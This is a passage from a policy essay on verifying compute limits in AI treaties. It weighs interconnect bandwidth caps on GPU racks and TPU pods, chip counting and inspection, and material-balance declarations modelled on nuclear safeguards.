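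The margin could be larger again for two reasons. First, nobody has demonstrated a 10,000-fold reduction on a large model. Covenant-72B's uploads were about 2,200 times smaller than if it had sent 16-bit gradients at every step, which would make the margin a little over 40. Second, text compresses well, and Scher and Thiergart think a token could take up less than one bit. Even at one bit per token, the 72 GPUs would need only 90 KB/s, so the original cap would be enough.

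Images are a bigger problem. If all four GPUs in the test shared the image generation, each accounted for up to 175 KB/s, and 72 of them would need almost 13 MB/s. That is as much as Scher and Thiergart allow for low-communication training of Llama, so no single cap could prevent that training while still permitting image generation. Better image compression would help. Scher and Thiergart also suggest setting separate limits for each direction, so that a model could receive images but send out only text. A few groups could generate images under closer supervision.

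### A looser cap for a whole rack

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* applies the idea to the GB200 NVL72. The company, which develops verification technology, would limit each rack to 1 Gbit/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. It calculates that a rack could read at most 450,000 tokens per second, or 5 to 6 MB/s with a generous allowance for internet traffic overhead. Requests with many images could reach 60 MB/s. The cap is about twice that, so Lucid expects that an honest operator would not notice it.

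| Cap per group | Proposed by | Is it enough for 1.4 MB/s of text? | Slowdown of a low-communication run that needs 13.1 MB/s | Time to load Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | Scher and Thiergart | Only with compression | 105 times | 75 days |
| 1 MB/s | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Only with compression | 13 times | 9 days |
| 1 Gbit/s | Lucid Computing | Yes | None | 1.8 hours |

A cap this loose would still cripple conventional training, but it would not stop the run that the cap of 1 Mbit/s was meant to prevent. Lucid Computing relies on a different obstacle, the rack's limited memory. Its design is meant to prevent anyone from training models about ten times as large as today's largest, which Lucid assumes have about 6 trillion parameters. Training a model with 60 trillion parameters needs at least 480 TB of memory, even at a low 8 bytes per parameter, and a rack has 13.5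 TB. One copy of the model would therefore occupy at least 36 racks. DiLoCo and similar methods need a full copy in every group, so a single rack could not serve as a group. If the developer split the model over several racks, activations would have to cross the capped links constantly.

The design also includes a router that sends each request to one of at least a hundred racks, chosen at random. Racks can't contact each other directly, so a rack that holds one part of a model has no reliable way to pass its results to the rack that holds the next part.

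Lucid Computing estimates that these measures together would make training such a model at least 350 times as expensive. Without them, about 440 racks could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. With them, the same racks would need almost 90 years, and finishing in three months would take about 150,000 racks. The penalty shrinks in proportion as the cap rises, so a cap of 10 Gbit/s would make training only 35 times as expensive.

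These figures are provisional. An AI research tool produced the estimates, and Lucid says in the design brief that it has neither built the system nor let anyone attack it. Lucid also acknowledges that the protection is weaker for smaller models and new training methods. For example, one rack can hold a full training copy of DeepSeek-V3. With Covenant-72B's reduction in traffic, a model of that size would need about 60 MB/s, half of what the 1 Gbit/s cap allows. The cap might therefore keep developers from training much larger models than today's, but it would not stop them from training more models of existing sizes.

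The design would also limit each rack to receiving requests and returning answers. If a task required searching the web or running a program, software outside the rack would have to do it and send the result back as a new request. Lucid Computing expects companies that serve text to manage this with modest changes. Researchers who debug code interactively, fine-tune models or write their own low-level software would have much more trouble.

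Lucid presents its design as a first step toward network taps, which copy the traffic of a group of chips so that a verifier can repeat some of the work and compare the results. Taps could provide stronger evidence, but they require a second, trusted set of computers and access to the models. An interconnect limit depends only on how much data passes, so it works even if the operator encrypts the data.

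### Changing methods and untrusted meters

Interconnect limits rest on the assumption that training needs far more traffic than inference. This is mainly true of the first, largest stage of training. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, which the limits have to allow. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers might also come to spend most of their computation on generating synthetic training data, which the limits would not slow either. Other methods train only a small share of a model's weights, so the chips have less data to exchange. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether interconnect limits would prevent such training.

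A tight cap would at least hinder reinforcement learning across many groups, because sending one updated copy of a model the size of INTELLECT-2 would take six days at 1 Mbit/s, compared with less than nine minutes at 1 Gbit/s.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, expect fixed sets to bring modest benefits in the near term but call their long-term value "increasingly questionable", because Streaming DiLoCo already needs only about a hundredth of the bandwidth of conventional training. A developer could also divide a run into tasks that each look permissible. Although their paper proposes a global "pause button" for AI training, which gives them good reason to want such tools to work, they recommend fixed sets only in combination with measures that track the total amount of computation.

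Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They think better methods probably won't fully close the gap between gradients and text, although regulators might have to adjust the cap repeatedly. The estimates for 72-GPU racks partly support the doubters, because faster inference raises the cap while better training methods reduce the traffic it has to block.

The meter is another weak point. In the test by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the inspected party would run the software on its own machines and report the results. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable" and see it mainly as a voluntary measure that companies could adopt within a few weeks. A treaty between rivals would need a separate device. Lucid Computing suggests that each side could build one and install the two in series, so traffic has to pass through both.

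Inspectors also have to rule out hidden connections. Scher and Thiergart propose inspections and enclosures that block radio signals, and consider these problems solvable. There is little evidence on this so far. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project, partly aimed at detecting excess network traffic, in which one team builds verification equipment and another tries to defeat it. It cites a review by Amodo that ranks this kind of testing among the least developed parts of the field.

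A cap that consists of network equipment is easy to remove. Regulators can therefore change the limit as methods improve, or lift it if large training runs become safe, but a state that left the treaty could also quickly restore its full training capacity. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a limit meant to last for decades would have to be more permanent. One option is a fixed set built into the chips, which would require waiting for new hardware.

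Some operators already limit outgoing traffic because a slow connection makes it harder to steal a model. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Anthropic's security measures include such limits. Experience with these limits would help with the engineering, but they usually apply to a whole data center, so they don't restrict traffic between racks.

### Racks fit the proposal, but TPU pods don't

The group of 128 H100s in the original example spans 16 scale-up domains, so the operator would have to put the cap somewhere inside the scale-out network. With 72-GPU racks, the domain is close to the proposed size, so the operator could leave NVLink alone and install the device where the network cables leave the rack. The treaty would then make the edge of the domain a limit on conventional training.

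The table applies the limit of 128 chips to other hardware.

| Hardware | Chips per domain | Groups of up to 128 chips | H100-equivalents per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 1 for every 16 servers | 128 |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 1 | 182 |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1 | 291 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 3 | About 100 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 64 | About 60 |
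| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 72 | About 300 |
| Google TPU 8t pod | 9,600 | 75 | About 410 |

A limit on the number of chips would thus allow a group of Google's newest chips almost seven times the capacity of a group of Huawei's. A limit of 128 H100-equivalents would treat the chips more equally, but even one GB200 rack would exceed it. Regulators would probably have to choose a higher limit and revise it with each generation of chips.

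Even a suitable group can do some training by itself, and a cap on outside links doesn't prevent this. At 40% utilization, a GB200 rack would reach the oversight threshold in MIRI's draft treaty (10²² FLOP) in less than two days and the prohibited level (10²⁴ FLOP) in about 160 days. An interconnect limit around racks is therefore better suited to thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, which would take the same rack over four years to reach.

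For a TPU pod, capping only the outside links would achieve much less, because an Ironwood pod can reach 10²⁵ FLOP in two weeks on its own. The operator would also have to cut the pod's internal network into dozens of parts. The natural place to cut is between the racks, where the links are optical. Each Ironwood rack has 64 chips, equivalent to about 150 H100s, which is close to the capacity of the original group, but the pod would become 144 separate machines. Google's optical switches can also reconnect racks within seconds, so a division that existed only in the switch settings would be a weak boundary. Inspectors would want the fibers unplugged or the switches sealed.

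Cutting up pods would also interfere with work that the limit is supposed to allow. Google built the TPU 8i largely for inference, and groups of 128 would split its 1,024-chip domain into eight. Permitted training runs that need more than one group would also become impractical, on both TPUs and GPUs. A treaty could leave some pods whole and require other monitoring for them, but Google would then have to accept more intrusive checks than operators of NVIDIA racks, who could prove their compliance for the same kind of work with a box on the cables.

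## Can an inspector see, count and recount these domains?

An inspector can count chips and racks on one visit and repeat the count on the next, but a count of the domains in use may be out of date within seconds. Cables and switches determine the largest domain an operator can form, and software determines how many of its chips work as one domain at a given time. A stable record has to list the largest possible domain, because only new hardware or cabling can change it.

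### What a rack shows

NVIDIA's racks are the easiest domains to inspect because their parts are standard and mostly in plain view. NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a guide to its own version of the GB200 NVL72, lists 18 compute trays with four GPUs each, nine switch trays and a backplane of copper cables. Four cartridges at the back of the rack hold the cables. NVIDIA (2024) gave the cartridges' dimensions and exact mounting positions to the Open Compute Project, which shares data-center designs. An inspector could compare a rack with these specifications without learning anything about its workload.

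In a hall with 100 racks, the inspector would count 1,800 compute trays, but a tray's front panel doesn't prove there are GPUs behind it. The IAEA mentions dummy fuel assemblies as a way to conceal missing nuclear material, and empty trays could conceal missing GPUs in the same way. Opening a random sample would help. If 5% of the trays were empty, an inspector who opened 60 of them would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one empty tray (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

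A full rack draws about 120 kilowatts. If the operator agreed to run every chip at full load for a few minutes, an inspector could use a power meter to detect missing chips. Without such a test, a low reading might only mean that the chips are idle.

The inspector can also count the ports that lead out of the domain. Each compute tray has four 400 Gbit/s adapters for the cluster network, plus two adapters with two ports each for storage and management. A rack therefore has 72 cluster ports and another 72 for storage and management, so an inspector who traced only the cluster network would miss half the ports.

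No NVLink cables should leave a standard rack, because its 72 GPUs use every port on the NVLink switches. But a domain can span several racks, such as the paired 36-GPU racks that NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* mentions. The Decoder reports that NVIDIA has announced NVL576, a system that joins eight racks into one domain with copper and optical links, and has built a working prototype based on the GB200 design. An inspector would have to check the switch trays and the cables between racks as well as the rack's label.

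### How mirrors set the size of a TPU domain

Google builds its large pods from cubes, which are blocks of 64 chips arranged 4 × 4 × 4. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026) describes this design for the generations from TPU v4 to TPU 8t, with fixed wiring inside each cube and adjustable optical connections between cubes. A cube fills one rack in a TPU v4 or Ironwood pod and two racks in a TPU 8t pod.

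*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes how the cubes are connected. Each cube has six faces with 16 optical links each, or 96 in total. Links at the same position on opposite faces lead to the same optical circuit switch, so every cube connects to 48 switches. Tiny movable mirrors inside each switch direct the light from one port to another.

When a cube works alone, the mirrors send light leaving one face back into the opposite face, which closes the rings of the torus. To join cubes A and B along one axis, the mirrors send A's light to B and B's light back to A. This changes two light paths in each of 16 switches and creates a block of 4 × 4 × 8, or 128 chips, without any recabling.

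Google calls such a group of chips a slice. On one day in November 2022, almost three quarters of the slices on its TPU v4 machines had fewer than 400 chips, and only 8% had 2,048 or more. None of the slice sizes that Jouppi and colleagues list for that day reached the full 4,096 chips of a pod. An inspector who mistook these slices for domains would have recorded many small groups, even though each pod could have worked as one machine.

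The largest possible domain is easier to establish, because light can't cross from one optical switch to another. Only cubes cabled to the same switches can join the same domain. Each TPU v4 switch has 128 working ports and each cube uses two, so a pod can have at most 64 cubes, or 4,096 chips. An inspector could check this by counting ports and tracing a sample of the fibers. Each switch also has 8 spare ports for tests and repairs, which the inspector might want to seal.

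The TPU 8i is harder to check in one respect. *Shiftfly* (2026), which proposes an alternative network for such chips, says that any selection of the TPU 8i's groups is already fully connected. An operator can therefore create a slice within a pod without changing any optical connection, and a record of the mirror settings wouldn't show the slice.

A pod can also grow between two visits. According to Jouppi and Swing (2023), a TPU v4 pod consists of 64 racks in eight groups of eight, and Google starts using each rack's 64-chip cube as soon as its chips and cables are in place. An inspector may, for example, find 40 racks in March and 64 in the same domain in June.

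### Dividing an NVLink rack

NVIDIA's customers can divide a rack too, without moving its copper cables. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* shows how to split 72 GPUs into two partitions of 36. The operator deletes the default partition, creates two empty ones, assigns the GPUs to them one by one and resets the GPUs. GPUs in different partitions can no longer exchange data over NVLink. NVIDIA advises pausing all work during the change, so operators are unlikely to do this without good reason.

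The software distinguishes the domain that the hardware allows from the one in use. NVIDIA's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers* explains that each GPU reports two identifiers. All GPUs in a GB200 or GB300 rack have the same "cluster UUID" because they share a physical NVLink network. Only GPUs in the same partition have the same "clique ID". A declaration could use the cluster UUID to identify the largest possible domain and the clique ID to identify the current one.

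Inspectors shouldn't rely on these identifiers alone, since they come from software that the operator controls. They can also be confusing even when the operator is honest. In NVIDIA's own example of a divided rack, all four GPUs in one tray report a different cluster UUID from the rest of the rack, probably because of an error in the documentation. NVIDIA's management software also lists serial numbers, but in the example all four GPUs in a tray share one. To tell chips apart, an inspector would have to record each GPU's own identifier.

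Splitting a rack doesn't prevent its halves from training a model together. NVIDIA says that partitions isolate only NVLink traffic, so the two groups of 36 can still exchange gradients through their network adapters, as separate racks do. TPU slices can do the same because their host computers remain connected to the data-center network. If a treaty let operators declare partitions as separate clusters, they could halve the size of each entry with a few commands and lose very little training capacity.

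### Spare and broken chips

An Ironwood pod has 144 cubes, more than its usual large jobs need. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), it can run four slices of 32 cubes (about 2,000 chips) each and keep 16 cubes as spares. Those spares contain 1,024 chips, a ninth of the pod, and have the computing capacity of about 2,400 H100s, or 13 GB200 racks. A declaration that covered only active chips would therefore leave out a substantial cluster.

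The TPU 8i has the same proportion of extra chips, with at most 1,024 of its 1,152 active, according to Tom's Hardware.

Spare chips matter for large jobs because some part of the machine is usually broken. In the older TPU v4 pods, each host computer served four chips, so one failed host made all four unavailable. Google could not realistically schedule two slices of 2,048 chips in a pod of 4,096, because a single failure would have left one slice incomplete. With only one such slice, half the pod was spare. Usable capacity therefore depends on both the sizes of the jobs and the number of working chips.

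A declaration should count installed chips, since an operator can switch a spare cube into a job within seconds. A software count would be lower because NVIDIA's default partition lists only healthy GPUs. A rack that reports 70 may hold 72, and a technician could repair the other two after the inspector leaves. The IAEA's rules for ending safeguards are a possible model for when to remove a broken chip from the declaration. Under those rules, safeguards can end when nuclear material has been used up, or has become so diluted or hard to recover that nobody could practicably use it again. The equivalent for a chip would be destroying it in front of an inspector.

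### How long does it take to merge domains?

The IAEA plans its inspections partly around "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. Material that a state could convert faster has to be detected sooner. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 weeks for pure plutonium compounds, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the processes.

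The equivalent for compute is the time an operator needs to turn separate groups of chips into one cluster.

| Change | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Join TPU cubes through optical switches | Milliseconds to about 10 seconds | Published figures |
| Start one job on racks that already share a network | Minutes | Estimate |
| Reunite two partitions of an NVLink rack | Less than an hour | Estimate from NVIDIA's procedure |
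| Add 25 cables between two halls | One day | Estimate |
| Re-cable a hall with 100 racks | About a month | Estimate |
| Build a large cluster with a new network | About four months | xAI's first Colossus cluster |

The cabling estimates assume 15 minutes to lay, connect and test each cable. A hall with 7,200 GPUs needs 7,200 cables to the first layer of switches and, at full bandwidth, about as many between the first layer and the second. Installing them all would take 3,600 hours of work, or 22 working days for a team of 20. The last row is based on xAI's statement that it built its first Colossus cluster, with 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days. That included fitting out the building, so a new network in a finished hall should take less time.

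An operator can join two halls without changing most of the existing cables. If there is already a duct between the halls, one technician could connect 25 cables of 400 Gbit/s each in a working day. Together they carry 10 Tbit/s, enough for conventional training of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B across two halls with 100 GB200 racks each.

If we assume, as the IAEA does, that the necessary equipment exists, chips on a shared network can be merged in minutes. That is far shorter than any of the IAEA's conversion times, and too short for any schedule of visits to catch. Re-cabling a hall takes about as long as converting plutonium from used fuel, so inspectors might notice it.

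The comparison makes compute look worse than it is, because a merged cluster still needs time to train a model. One hundred GB200 racks would need about 160 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization, and an Ironwood pod about 136 days. Two halls of 100 such racks each, working together, would need about 80 days, so an inspector who visited monthly would come at least twice during the run. But a rack that takes part in a forbidden run looks the same as any other, so the visits would help only if the inspector could also check what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues propose doing this with network taps and with sensors that measure quantities such as power use.

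### The domain as a material balance area

Chips suit a material balance area better than most nuclear material does, because they are separate objects that inspectors can count exactly. Plutonium in a processing plant sticks to pipes, and every measurement of it has some error. But if the records show 7,200 GPUs and the inspector finds 7,196, measurement error can't explain the difference, and the most likely explanation is a missing four-GPU tray.

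An inspector could draw a balance area around each domain, but repairs would make the records tedious to keep. If 5% of the chips in a 100-rack hall need replacing each year, technicians would replace about one a day, and each repair would take one tray out of a balance area and bring another in. If the whole site is a single area, the operator has to report only deliveries and removals, and the inspector can concentrate on the loading dock.

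A larger area also leaves fewer opportunities for borrowing, in which a state covers a shortage during an inspection by bringing in material from another facility. A state could still borrow trays from another site. Inspectors could counter this by recording the chips' identifiers or by visiting several sites on the same day.

Scher and Thiergart likewise prefer to track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centers, partly because distributed training can make many data centers act as one. In their low-tech version, inspectors count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips stay where they are.

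The weakness of a balance area for compute is that an operator can merge two racks or two halls into one training cluster just by sending data between them, without changing the recorded totals. Nuclear accounting has a similar-looking category called rebatching, in which a state reports a decrease in one batch of material and a matching increase in another, while the area's total stays the same. Rebatching uranium can be only a change in the records, such as a new name for a batch, but regrouping chips changes the size of the model they can train.

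Operators could report every regrouping, but the reports would be of little use to an inspector. *Shiftfly* notes that operators set the optical switches when they schedule a job, and that jobs last from minutes to days. A busy pod could therefore generate dozens of reports a day, nearly all of them about ordinary work.

Nuclear safeguards offer a better way to record the connections. Before nuclear material arrives at a new facility, the state has to submit design information, including the layout and the planned flow of material, and it has to submit an update when it plans a relevant change. The IAEA uses this information to list the essential equipment, meaning the items that affect what the facility can do. For a data center, the list would include NVLink switch trays, optical circuit switches, scale-out network switches and every fiber that leaves the site. The inspector would verify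 these items by looking at them, as with the chips.

### A sample declaration

Suppose one hall at a site holds 100 GB200 NVL72 racks and one Ironwood pod. Few operators would combine them this way, but the example shows how one form could cover both. The figures for domains in use are invented.

| Entry | GB200 NVL72 racks | Ironwood pod |
|---|---|---|
| Installed chips, counted as packages | 7,200 in 1,800 trays | 9,216 in 2,304 trays |
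| Capacity at dense 16-bit speed | 18,200 H100-equivalents | 21,500 H100-equivalents |
| Largest domains the cabling allows | 100 domains of 72 chips | 1 domain of 9,216 chips |
| Domains in use during the inspection | 98 of 72 chips and 4 of 36 | 4 of 2,048 chips, with 1,024 chips spare |
| Ports leading out of the domains | 7,200 for the cluster network, 7,200 for storage and management | Network ports of 2,304 host computers |
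| Power at full load | About 12 megawatts | Almost 10 megawatts |

The site is the balance area, with 16,416 chips and about 39,700 H100-equivalents. The domains are groups of chips within it, so they don't need separate balances. The inspector notes the domains in use but draws no conclusion from them, since they may change within an hour.

A separate list gives each link's two ends, number of fibers, current speed and the highest speed that the switches at both ends support. For example, the operator might declare 24 pairs of fibers to a hall two kilometers away. Four pairs carry 400 Gbit/s each, or 1.6 Tbit/s in total, but the switches have 800 Gbit/s ports for all 24 pairs, or 19.2 Tbit/s. Sending the gradients of Llama 3.1 405B would take about four seconds at the current speed and a third of a second at the highest. The operator could upgrade to the highest speed in a day by plugging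 in new transceivers.

The form also determines what the operator has to report between inspections. The operator doesn't have to report moving a tray between racks within the site, splitting a rack or forming a new slice. A delivery of chips changes the inventory, so the operator reports it as a transfer. New fiber or faster transceivers change the design, so the operator has to announce them in advance. If the operator connects the hall to its neighbor for joint training, every number in the table stays the same, and the only change to the declaration is a new entry in the list of links.
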